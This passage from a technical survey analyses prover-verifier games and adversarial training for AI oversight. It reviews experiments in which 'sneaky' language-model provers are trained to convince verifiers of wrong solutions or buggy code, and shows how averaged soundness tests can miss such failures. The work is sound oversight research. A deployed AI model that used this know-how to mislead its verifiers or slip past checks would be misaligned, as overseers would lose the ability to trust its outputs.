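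All these methods train on existing examples. Panaganti and colleagues' adversary can shift weight among its 14,100 problems, but it can't add new ones. A fitted tail can indicate how bad the missing examples might be, but a verifier needs examples of a new kind of misleading program to learn to reject it.

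## Adversarial training on hard inputs

To get examples of a new kind, a developer can train something to look for them. Hammond and Adam-Day add a third player to their game for this purpose. The adversary sees the verifier's and the prover's strategies, then picks one true claim *t* and one false claim *f* on which to score them. If *ℓ*(*t*) and *ℓ*(*f*) are the verifier's error probabilities on those claims after it has talked to the prover, the losses are

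*L*ᵛ = *ℓ*(*t*) + *ℓ*(*f*)

*L*ᵖ = *ℓ*(*t*) − *ℓ*(*f*)

*L*ᵃ = −*ℓ*(*t*) − *ℓ*(*f*)

The adversary's loss is the negative of the verifier's, so the adversary gains when the verifier accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. The prover gains from acceptance in either case, so its incentives match the adversary's on false claims and oppose them on true ones.

In the five-program example, an adversary facing verifier A picks program 5 and any correct program, which gives the verifier a loss of 1.05. Against verifier B it picks program 5 and either program 1 or program 3, for a loss of 0.70.

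### Why the equilibria match those of the worst-case game

By Proposition 10, a prover and verifier form an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium of the worst-case game if and only if adding some adversary strategy gives an approximate equilibrium of the three-player game. In that game, the verifier commits first, the prover second and the adversary last. The adversary must play an exact best response, while the other two keep their tolerances from the worst-case game.

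1. The adversary moves last, so both other strategies are fixed when it chooses. Its loss has one term for each claim, and it can choose the claims independently. Its best response is therefore the true claim with the highest error, *c*, and the false claim with the highest error, *s*.
2. Given that response, the verifier loses *c* + *s* and the prover loses *c* − *s*. These are the losses of the worst-case game.
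3. A verifier and prover that anticipate the adversary therefore face the same losses as before for every pair of strategies. The prover's approximate best responses are the same, and so are the verifier's approximately optimal commitments.
4. Removing the adversary from an equilibrium of the three-player game leaves an equilibrium of the worst-case game. In the other direction, adding an adversary that picks the two worst claims completes the equilibrium.

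Ties don't matter here, because all tied pairs have the same two errors. But a worst claim must exist. If the error approached 0.5 as programs got longer but never reached it, the adversary would have no exact best response. Limiting program length prevents this.

The verifier and prover must be fixed before the two claims are chosen. A verifier fixed afterwards could accept one claim and reject the other, as the trivial verifier does. A prover fixed afterwards could use a setting that suits those two claims, but in use it needs one setting for all claims.

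Hammond and Adam-Day say the result merely formalises the intuition that an adversary is a natural way to target the worst case. The problems with the tolerances in Theorem 8 carry over to it unchanged.

### One round of training

A training loop that respects this order could look like this:

1. Freeze the verifier and the prover. The adversary proposes many true and false claims, and several conversations on each give an estimate of the verifier's error.
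2. Take the worst true claim and the worst false claim, confirm their labels, and measure both errors again with fresh conversations.
3. Give the prover one gradient step on this pair, then go back to step 1. Continue until the prover is close to its best response.
4. Search once more, and give the verifier one gradient step on the new worst pair.
5. Store the pair and include it in later searches, so that the verifier doesn't forget old lessons.

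The adversary adapts fastest and the verifier slowest, which extends two-timescale learning to three players.

Step 2 requires fresh conversations because the maximum of many noisy estimates is too high. Suppose the verifier's true error is 0.1 on each of 100 candidates, and the adversary runs 20 conversations on each. At least one candidate will probably show six or more errors, giving an estimated error of at least 0.3.

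The loop also takes a lot of compute. Each of these searches uses 2,000 conversations, so with ten searches per verifier update and 10,000 updates, training requires 200 million conversations.

### Danskin's theorem

In step 4, the verifier treats the pair as fixed, although a slightly different verifier might have a different worst pair. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. Let *F*(*v*) be the largest error *ℓ*(*v*, *x*) over all allowed inputs *x*. In the version that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use to train image classifiers, the set of inputs must be compact and the gradient of *ℓ* in *v* must be continuous. If exactly one input *x*\* then has the largest error,

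∇*F*(*v*) = ∇ᵥ*ℓ*(*v*, *x*\*)

Suppose the set of programs is finite, and therefore compact. Every program other than *x*\* has a strictly lower error at *v*, so a small enough change in *v* can't make any of them the worst. The maximum near *v* is therefore the error on *x*\*.

This is also why the verifier needs no response term for the adversary, whose loss is the opposite of the verifier's. The theorem doesn't remove the response term for the prover.

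When several inputs *x* tie for the highest loss, moving the verifier's weights *v* in a direction *h* changes the worst-case loss at a rate equal to the largest value of *h* · ∇ᵥ*ℓ*(*v*, *x*) among those inputs. Suppose a verifier with two weights has an error of 0.40 on each of two false claims, with gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of size 0.01 against the first gradient lowers the first error to 0.35 but raises the second to 0.43, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of the same size against the average gradient, (1, 0), lowers both errors to 0.39.

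Madry and colleagues overlooked this case when they claimed in a corollary that the verifier can lower its worst-case loss by stepping against the gradient at any worst input, as long as that gradient is not zero. They proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but when several inputs tie for worst, it can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre et al., 2023) gives a counterexample and shows that a smaller learning rate doesn't help. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the same risk for language models, where a step that fixes one adversarial example may make the model more sensitive to others.

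Such ties are common when training minimises the largest of several errors. To handle them, Latorre and colleagues look for the steepest direction that takes several worst inputs into account. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small images, this improved robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But Latorre and colleagues admit that the usual method still did better on one common type of network, and that current theory can't explain why.

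### What a limited adversary misses

Danskin's theorem requires the true worst input. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that an input with lower loss can give a useless direction, or none. If the adversary returns only claims that the verifier already judges perfectly, the gradient is zero and training stops, even if some other claim fools the verifier every time.

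Madry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is still useful because it is the true maximum within a smaller set of inputs, so training on it improves the network against an adversary confined to that set. Their results fit this reading. They trained a CIFAR10 network against a search that took seven gradient steps to alter each image. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when the attacker took 100 steps instead of 40 and had 20 attempts instead of one. Accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker could make somewhat larger changes than those in training.

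Finding the adversary's true maximum is NP-hard in general, so *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (Fiez, Jin and colleagues, 2021) assumes instead that the adversary has a fixed list of search algorithms and uses whichever gives the learner the highest loss. The learner minimises its loss against those algorithms, and its gradient includes a term for how their outputs change with the learner's weights. This term is zero at an exact interior maximum, but remains if the search stops before reaching one.

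For example, let the verifier's loss be ½(1 − *v*)² + *vy* − ½*y*², where the adversary picks the number *y*. The loss is highest at *y* = *v*, but an adversary that starts at *y* = 0 and takes one gradient step of size 0.5 reaches only *y* = 0.5*v*.

| | *v* | Loss the adversary finds | True worst-case loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Exact adversary** | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **One step, change in output counted** | 0.57 | 0.214 | 0.255 |
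| **One step, output treated as fixed** | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.278 |

The weak adversary makes the verifier look better than it is in both cases, but counting the change in its output recovers most of the loss.

Fiez, Jin and colleagues prove that if the search algorithms respond smoothly to the learner's weights, gradient descent reaches a nearly flat point, with slope *ε*, in on the order of 1/*ε*⁴ steps. Gradient descent can't cycle, because the adversary starts from scratch every round. Searches that take several gradient steps meet the smoothness condition, but the bound on how sharply they respond can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A bound that starts at 1 and grows by 10% per step reaches 2.6 after 10 steps and about 13,800 after 100. The researchers believe such growth is rare in practice. Their theory doesn't cover searches that project the input back within limits, as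 Madry and colleagues' search does.

In a small test on handwritten digits, networks were trained against a 10-step search, then attacked with different step counts, different step sizes and a different optimiser. Networks were more robust when training accounted for the change in the adversary's output than with ordinary adversarial training, which did much better than training without an adversary.

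The guarantee still applies only to the listed algorithms. If the adversary is a language model that has written 1,000 test programs, the verifier can minimise its worst error on those programs, but the theorem does not bound its error on any others.

### Where the labels come from

The adversary's strategy is, by definition, one true claim and one false claim, so something has to establish which is which for claims that nobody has seen before. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that the adversary can output any input, and they acknowledge that this is a strong assumption that may not always hold. When it does, they say, learning can be more efficient than with a fixed data set.

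Wrong labels do more harm here than in a fixed data set, because the adversary selects for them. Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and the verifier gives the wrong verdict on 5% of claims. About 16% of its apparent errors are due to wrong labels. If the verifier improves and is wrong on only 0.5% of claims, that share rises to 67%, so the adversary would mostly be finding wrong labels.

For code, a test suite can supply many of the labels. Hammond and Adam-Day used APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems with human-written solutions and an average of about 13 tests each. They asked GPT-4o-mini to add a subtle bug to a correct solution, and kept the result only if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. The verifier needs labels only during training, so once trained it can judge programs that have no tests.

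Tests give reliable labels only for false claims. A program that fails a correct test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still have a bug. For true claims, the adversary could start from a trusted solution and make changes that can't affect the program's behavior, such as renaming variables.

Test suites also miss rare bugs, which matter most because a verifier is likely to miss them too. If a bug appears on one input in 1,000, 13 random tests catch it only 1.3% of the time, and the adversary can't use the program as a false claim unless a test catches the bug. Hammond and Adam-Day prompted GPT-4o-mini for bugs that affect a small fraction of inputs, but the filter favoured bugs that were easier to trigger. GPT-4o-mini also got no information about the verifier's mistakes, so it was a source of hard examples and not an adversary in the sense of Proposition 10.

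Some labels are known from how the examples were made. Hammond and Adam-Day made isomorphic pairs of graphs for their experiments by shuffling a graph's vertices. Planting an error in a checked proof likewise produces a proof that is known to be wrong, although planted errors may not resemble the ones a strong prover would make.

Many important claims allow neither approach. No test can show whether a research plan is sound or whether a long summary omits something important. People would have to supply the labels, and the adversary would then find the claims that people misjudge, which are the ones they wanted a verifier for.

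### Searching for inputs and searching for messages

It's easy to confuse the adversary with a misleading prover, because both look for ways to make the verifier fail. The adversary searches over claims, and the prover searches over what to say about a given claim. A test that covers only one of these can miss a serious weakness. Here are a verifier's invented probabilities of accepting two buggy programs:

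| | Honest answers | Misleading answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ordinary buggy program** | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Unusual buggy program** | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The highest error a developer finds is 0.10 if they train a misleading prover but test only the ordinary program, or if an adversary finds the unusual program but the prover stays honest. They find the error of 0.90 only by searching for a misleading prover and an unusual program together. Anil and colleagues attacked a frozen verifier by searching over messages, so they could not have found a failure that needs an unusual input.

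One model could both choose false claims and argue for them, since both jobs involve getting the verifier to accept a false claim. True claims need a separate model to choose them, because a prover would pick ones that the verifier already accepts, and training would miss the correct programs that the verifier wrongly rejects.

### When the adversary blocks the task

The definition of a proof system requires completeness only with the intended prover, so the adversary doesn't need to control the messages on true claims. If it did control them, it would learn to send nothing. A verifier that needs help can't recognise a true claim from a blank message, so it would either keep failing or learn to accept claims without evidence, which would make it unsound.

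*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this behaviour self-sabotage. A player self-sabotages when it acts against its own interests in the underlying game because its training rewards it for harming a partner. In the paper's simplest example, one player chooses A or B and its partner chooses C, D or E. They do well if they coordinate on A and C or on B and D, but E gives both −1 whatever the first player does. An adversarial partner always plays E, so the first player learns nothing from it.

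The proposed solution requires the adversary's strategy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. E is never a best response, so the adversary must choose between C and D. The first player then learns to mix A and B equally, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 against any such partner.

Rational Policy Gradient (RPG) enforces this with an extra player, the manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well with the manipulator, so it never has a reason to sabotage. The manipulator uses opponent shaping to steer what the adversary learns:

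1. Copy the adversary and let the copy take one or more learning steps with the manipulator as its partner.
2. Pair the updated copy with the agent under attack, called the victim, and record the victim's reward.
3. Differentiate through the copy's learning steps, and update the manipulator to make that reward lower.
4. Give the real adversary one learning step with the manipulator.

The adversary also plays a small share of its training games with the victim, so that playing with the victim later isn't completely new to it. The manipulator is no longer needed after training.

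In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent trained with copies of itself scored 240 when paired with a copy, but 4.6 with a partner found by RPG. The partner was willing to cook, but it walked round the kitchen anticlockwise while the agent's strategy relied on everyone going clockwise, so they blocked each other.

Lauffer and colleagues also tested agents against attacks that differed from their training. In this game, two players collect coloured coins without seeing each other and earn 1 if their coins match. One attack looked for a partner that lowered the agent's reward. The other, a regret attack, looked for a partner with which a second agent did much better than the victim. The average rewards were:

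| Training method | Sabotaging partner | RPG attack on reward | RPG regret attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Self-play** | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| **Ordinary adversarial training** | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Adversarial training with RPG** | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| **Regret training with RPG** | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The agents in the third row had trained against attacks on reward and still scored 0.72 against the regret attack, which is encouraging. The self-play agents in the first row seemed almost perfect under one attack but did very badly under the other, so surviving a single kind of attack is weak evidence of robustness. These were small networks in a simple game, and Lauffer and colleagues have no proof that RPG converges to rational strategies. *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2023) also shows that adversarial training can reduce robustness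 to some visible changes to images when training data are scarce.

RPG would need a further restriction to train provers. Against a verifier that ignores all messages, every message is a best response, including a blank one. The rationality condition therefore rules out no messages unless the possible partners are limited, for example to verifiers that belong to valid proof systems.

An adversary that picks only the claims can still set an impossible task, as the hostile driver does in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. It can choose a true claim that no verifier of this size could confirm. Rewarding the adversary for the verifier's error minus the error of a second, equally small verifier, as in the regret attack, would discourage this. But the game would then have different losses, so Proposition 10 would no longer apply.

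### Relaxed adversarial training

There are some inputs that no adversary can produce. For example, suppose a verifier accepts every program that contains a digital signature made with a certain secret key. A prover that has the key can produce such a program, but an adversary without the key can't.

Relaxed adversarial training, proposed for such cases, lets the adversary describe a class of inputs, such as "programs signed with this key", instead of producing a concrete input. An overseer then estimates how likely the verifier is to fail on inputs in that class. In a related approach, latent adversarial training, the adversary changes the verifier's activations, the numbers the network computes internally. The adversary could switch on whatever pattern represents a valid signature, without needing a signature.

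Suppose the adversary can add any vector of length at most *ε* to the activations that a false claim produces. The relaxed error is the highest probability of acceptance it can reach this way. If every false claim that the adversary can't generate has activations within *ε* of those of a known false claim, the highest relaxed error on the known claims is an upper bound on the error for the missing ones. An ordinary adversary gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Because activations are continuous, the adversary can search them by gradient, which it can't do directly with text. But if the search doesn't find the true maximum, its result is not guaranteed to be an upper bound.

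Choosing *ε* is difficult. If it's too small, the bound doesn't cover the missing inputs. If it's too large, a true claim and a false claim can lead to the same activations. The verifier then treats both claims alike, so its relaxed total error is at least 1 and can never be used to show that the system is valid. A correct program and a buggy one may differ by only a few characters, and a weak verifier may represent them almost identically. The method therefore works best for a verifier that already separates true claims from false ones internally but sometimes fails to use the difference in its output.

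## What has been trained, and how near it comes

The main experiments with language models as provers and verifiers use much simpler training than the methods in the last few sections. They appear in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI; Hammond and Adam-Day's paper; and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Kim and Lee. All three studies train on averages and rely on repetition to make the verifier robust. None adds a response term, shapes the opponent's learning or trains on the worst claim.

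| | Order of training | What the verifier learns from | What the prover learns from | How the study tests soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Kirchner and colleagues** | Verifier, then prover | Stored right and wrong solutions | Rewards from the frozen verifier | New provers attack the frozen verifier |
| **Hammond and Adam-Day, graphs** | Both at once | Rewards for correct verdicts | Rewards for acceptance | Accuracy on new graphs |
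| **Hammond and Adam-Day, code** | Both in every round | Its own correct verdicts | Its own successful arguments | Ten conversations per program |
| **Kim and Lee** | Prover, then verifier | Stored right and wrong solutions | Rewards from the frozen verifier | Steps the misleading prover needs in training |

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues wanted large models to write solutions that people can check. Their prover writes solutions to mathematics problems, and a smaller verifier scores how likely each final answer is to be right. The prover is one model with two roles. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role.

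The claim here is that a particular solution has the right answer. The sneaky prover chooses which false claim to make and how to argue for it, so it does part of the adversary's job, but it can't choose the problem.

Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution, between 0 and 1, and let *q* be 1 if the solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The theorem needs two conditions on the prover's reward *r*(*v*, *q*):

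- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

The verifier minimises its average classification loss on an equal mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. The theorem says that a verifier and a helpful prover are error-free exactly when they belong to a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The more useful half, that equilibria are error-free, has a short proof:

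1. A perfect verifier has a loss of 0 whatever the prover does, so any verifier that leads optimally must also have a loss of 0.
2. Suppose such a verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above 0. The sneaky prover would then submit that solution or a more convincing incorrect one, because it earns more than an incorrect solution with a score of 0 or any correct solution.
3. The verifier's loss would then be above 0, which contradicts step 1. The verifier therefore gives every incorrect solution a score of 0.
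4. The helpful prover always submits a correct solution, because nothing else fits its role. As the verifier's loss is 0, that solution gets a score of 1.

This game has finite rewards and a separate reward for the helpful role, so it avoids the problem with ties in Anil and colleagues' game.

The theorem still assumes that a perfect verifier is available and that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't fit these assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

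### What happened in each round

The researchers used grade-school word problems, with 100,000 synthetic ones added, and gave half to the prover and half to the verifier. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier restarted from its original weights and trained on solutions from the base prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers right and wrong.
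2. The prover restarted from its own original weights and trained against the frozen verifier with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update.

For a correct solution *z*₁ and an incorrect solution *z*₂ to the same problem, the verifier's loss was essentially

−log *σ*(*V*(*z*₁) − *V*(*z*₂))

where *V* is an unrestricted score and *σ* is the sigmoid. (The printed formula omits the minus sign.) A small penalty on *V*² kept the scores centred on 0. This loss rewards the verifier for ranking solutions correctly, so the verifier has no completeness or soundness error until someone chooses a threshold for acceptance.

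The verifier was not a Stackelberg leader, even though it trained first in each round. It learned to judge solutions written by earlier provers, so its gradient had no term for how the prover would respond to changes in the verifier. The prover came much closer to being a Stackelberg follower, since it had thousands of steps to adapt to a fixed verifier.

Leaving out the response term would do no harm if the prover could adjust its two roles independently. But the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because it shared weights with the sneaky prover. If so, the response term was probably not zero.

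### A reward that broke the theorem's conditions worked better

The most successful reward compared each solution with others that the prover had written for the same problem in the same role. If *V*′ is the solution's score minus the average score of that batch, the prover received:

- *V*′ if the score was above average and the solution fitted its role
- −*V*′ if the score was above average and the solution didn't fit its role
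- −1 if the score was average or lower

A sneaky prover therefore received −1 for an incorrect solution with *V*′ = −0.1, but would have received −0.5 for a correct solution with *V*′ = 0.5. This violates the theorem's first condition, because a solution that didn't fit the role received more than one that did.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that met both conditions, except that the range of scores differed. The prover received the verifier's score if its solution fitted its role and a fixed penalty otherwise. With this reward, the sneaky prover didn't consistently need longer to fool the verifier in later rounds.

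The researchers attribute this to the two roles quickly developing different styles, so that a verifier can get a low loss by recognising the sneaky prover's style without learning to check mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small classifier to tell which role had written a solution. With the more successful reward, the classifier could separate the roles almost perfectly by the end of the first round but was close to chance throughout the last round. The roles stayed easy to separate with the reward that satisfied the theorem.

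At an exact equilibrium this shortcut wouldn't matter, because a sneaky prover would copy the helpful prover's style. The theorem doesn't establish which rewards make that equilibrium easy to reach.

The verifier's size mattered too. Training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's pretraining compute, but at 1/10,000 it became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

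### Attacks on the frozen verifiers

To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifier from each round and trained new provers to fool it. These provers had only the sneaky role, so they shared no weights with a helpful prover. Each was trained with one of three rewards: the two described above and the verifier's score alone.

Robustness was measured by the number of training steps an attack needed to succeed, up to 8,000. This number generally rose over five rounds. After the first round, none of the attacks beat a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute. Verifiers with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the fifth round.

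This is close to what soundness requires, because the attacker adapts to a fixed verifier. But success was defined by averages. For the two role-based rewards, an attack succeeded when 95% of the sneaky solutions were wrong and their average score matched that of the helpful prover's correct solutions.

Suppose correct solutions score 1 on average, and a sneaky prover finds wrong solutions that score 2 on 30% of problems and −1 on the rest. Its average score is −0.1, so the attack counts as a failure, even though the verifier scores its wrong solutions higher than the average correct one on those 30%. A verifier can therefore withstand all three attacks and still have a soundness error of 1.

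Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete, and another of their experiments shows why a variety of attacks matters. They trained a prover with no assigned role and rewarded it with the verifier's score whether its solution was right or wrong, much like the prover in Anil and colleagues' game. Over the rounds, this prover generally took longer to find high-scoring wrong solutions, but the resulting verifiers only sometimes became more robust to the two role-based attacks.

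### Accuracy and human checking

Training for checkability reduced accuracy. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

The more accurate prover wrote solutions that were hard to follow. It solved each problem several times in different ways, and late in training its text became largely unintelligible. In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgements of solutions, with 45 seconds for each. They became slower and less accurate as the correctness-only prover trained. The trend was the opposite with the helpful prover, and by the end people could judge its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems.

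Two details limit this result. In each round, the researchers excluded about a third of the problems because they had only correct or only incorrect solutions for them. The incorrect solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, not attempts to mislead.

People judged sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot, in which ten participants had a minute per solution. Their accuracy fell from round to round. This may be because solutions that fool a small model also fool people, or it could be fatigue, since the participants saw the rounds in order over a month. There is better evidence that the sneaky solutions became subtler. When GPT-4 scored small portions of them, the average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion remained clearly flawed.

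### Questions about graphs

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier reads a finished solution and can't query the prover about it. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers that can query the prover, starting with small networks and pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices. The claim to be verified was that the two graphs are isomorphic, the opposite of the claim in the graph protocol from the background section.

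The verifier's network was given only two layers, compared with the prover's five, to limit what the verifier could do alone. Telling some pairs of graphs apart takes several rounds of comparing each vertex's neighbours, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on, and each layer can perform one such round.

Both players trained with independent PPO, in which each treats the other as part of its environment. This is a noisy form of simultaneous gradient descent. The players also had the same learning rate, so neither the update rule nor the speed of learning made the verifier a leader.

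Across ten random seeds, verifiers that could question one prover learned to classify the test graphs almost perfectly. They could do this by picking a random vertex in one graph and asking the prover for the matching vertex in the other. If the prover can return a similar vertex, the graphs are probably isomorphic. Verifiers gained most from the prover when they were too small to solve the task alone.

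Verifiers didn't improve under the other protocols, which included debate, a game with two cooperating provers, and the one-message game of Anil and colleagues. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this mainly to the task. In the one-message game the verifier can't ask for a vertex, and with two provers the method is harder to learn. Proving isomorphism doesn't require questions, since a full list of matching vertices would be a short proof, but each message in this experiment could name only individual vertices.

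Another experiment on the zero-knowledge game added the leak to the prover's loss with different weights. Leaks tended to be smaller at larger weights. This is weaker than the theorem's condition because the experiment measured the average leak instead of the largest, and because the prover traded leakage against persuasion instead of treating reduced leakage as a secondary aim.

### Questions about code

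The code experiment used GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, with 4,877 programming questions. Each question had one correct program and one with a planted bug. In the one-prover game, the prover always argued for acceptance, in answers of up to 150 words.

Hammond and Adam-Day trained both models for eight rounds by expert iteration. In each round, they collected conversations, kept the ones in which a model had earned a reward, and fine-tuned that model to imitate them. They restarted from the models' original weights every round and trained on all the successes collected so far. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not give users access to the gradients that would be needed to compute a response term.

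Expert iteration is poorly suited to reducing worst-case loss because it trains only on runs in which the verifier judged correctly. A program that the verifier judges correctly with probability 0.9 supplies nine times as many training examples as one it judges correctly with probability 0.1. A program it always gets wrong supplies none, so the training set leaves out the programs that determine the worst-case loss.

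On average, every protocol was somewhat more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The game with one questioned prover and the game with two did best, gaining around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day report that both games had a low rate of false negatives and a high rate of true positives. Both rates measure how often the verifier accepts correct programs, so neither measures soundness.

Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone began by rejecting too many programs, and expert iteration made this worse because the verifier's successes were mostly rejections. The debate verifier had the same problem because one debater argued that the program was wrong, and it's easier to argue that a program has one bug than that it has none.

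Hammond and Adam-Day then tried stabilised expert iteration. For a share of the conversations, they replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one and kept the conversation whatever the verifier had said. This share fell steadily from 80% to 0. The verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while some interactive protocols got slightly better and others slightly worse. The 11% figure therefore overstates how much interaction adds to a well-trained verifier. Interaction does seem to help before any training, since GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with the prover than without it at every difficulty level.

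Stabilised training also improved every protocol on the paper's measure of worst-case performance. This makes sense, because programs that the verifier always misjudged could now enter its training data.

The paper's experiments don't use the more advanced methods it describes for Stackelberg equilibria and worst-case losses, and they don't use reinforcement learning for the code task. The paper lists this as a limitation. In their conference slides, Hammond and Adam-Day say there is "still much progress to be made on training algorithms".

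### Is "always wrong" the worst case?

To measure worst-case performance on code, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten. If the verifier is wrong with probability *e* on a program, that program counts with probability *e*¹⁰:

| Chance of a wrong verdict | Chance of being counted |
| --- | --- |
| **0.50** | 0.001 |
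| **0.80** | 0.107 |
| **0.90** | 0.349 |
| **0.99** | 0.904 |

A verifier that flips a coin would therefore score almost perfectly, misjudging only about 0.1% of programs all ten times, although its total error is 1 and its verdicts are worthless. A verifier that always gives the same verdict on a given program and is right on 90% of programs would score 10%, which looks a hundred times worse.

So the measure depends partly on how random the verdicts are. This affects the paper's comparison, because the verifier trained alone became very consistent, judging most programs either almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly. In most of the interactive protocols, training left the spread of accuracies roughly unchanged. Part of the interactive protocols' advantage on this measure may come from more varied conversations rather than better judgement of the hardest programs.

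Finding several programs that the verifier always misjudges is good evidence of a worst-case error above one half. If no program had an error that high, a test set of about 975 programs would be expected to contain less than one that is always misjudged. If the misjudged programs include both correct and buggy ones, the total error is probably above 1 and the system isn't valid. The published percentage combines the two kinds, so it doesn't show whether both were always misjudged.

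The measure also uses only the prover from training. Suppose that prover fools the verifier on a buggy program 20% of the time, but a prover with more training could do so 95% of the time. The measure would almost never count this program. Retraining a prover against the frozen verifier, as Anil et al. and Kirchner et al. did, could reveal the failure.

A better test would combine the two approaches by retraining the prover, then estimating the verifier's error on each program and reporting the largest error on correct programs and the largest on buggy ones. Ten conversations per program would be too few for these estimates, and the worst programs would need retesting with fresh conversations, as in the adversarial training loop.

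Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler attack that required no training. They told a language-model prover to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of these defences in two stress tests. A prover that only follows instructions doesn't learn from its failed attempts, though, so these tests are weaker evidence of soundness than tests against a retrained prover would be.

### Separating the answer from the proof

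Kim and Lee (2026) try to remove the legibility tax by splitting the work between two models. A solver trains only to get the right answer, and then stays fixed. A translator rewrites the solver's solution so that a small verifier can check it. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, and in its sneaky role, it must argue for a wrong one. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer, so it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

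By their theorem, play is at a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one. The proof is close to that of Kirchner and colleagues, but it also covers problems that the solver gets wrong. On those problems, a faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and the verifier should reject it. Reaching this equilibrium therefore doesn't make the solver more accurate.

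The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the solver and translators and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier. In each of eight rounds, the translators trained against the latest verifier, and then a new verifier trained on outputs from all rounds so far. Each round's outputs had twice the weight of the previous round's, so the latest round made up just over half of the verifier's training mixture.

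This reverses the order in which Kirchner and colleagues described their rounds. Both procedures alternate in the same way but stop at different points. Kim and Lee train their last verifier on the last translators and do not then train a new sneaky translator against it.

The training reward again differs from the theorem's, which rewards a faithful translator for making the solver's answer convincing even when the answer is wrong. In training, when the answer was wrong, a translation that scored above average received a penalty equal to its score, and one that scored below average received a larger penalty of 2. On wrong answers, the translator was therefore penalized least when its score was barely above average.

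On 1,024 test problems, the models had these accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| **Untrained Llama 2** | 9.6% |
| **Solver** | 57.0% |
| **Solver with translator** | 56.9% |
| **Ordinary prover-verifier game** | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the system had almost no legibility tax. But a translator that copied the solver's text word for word would have the same accuracy. The result is interesting only if the translations are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and better organised. Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people.

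One of their published examples suggests that a shorter solution isn't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator calculated 126 for today and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it calculated 126 and gave the answer 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same steps and gave the answer 126. A reader has to supply the missing step to tell which answer is right.

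The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Accuracy in that game was 35 points below the solver's, compared with 20 points in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee used different models and a different learning algorithm from that experiment, and they stopped the ordinary game at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. They suggest the game's prover may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof. Giving it that space would test more fairly whether a separate translator is necessary.

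### Learned verifiers for harder mathematics

Other recent work trains verifiers mainly to improve mathematical reasoning. *RL Tango* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier together with a generator that writes solutions. The verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose throughout training. Although the verifier trained without labels for individual steps, it outperformed other verifiers with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProcessBench, a set of competition-level problems with errors marked step by step.

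These are average scores on solutions that don't adapt to the verifier, so they don't show how well it would resist a generator trained to exploit its mistakes.

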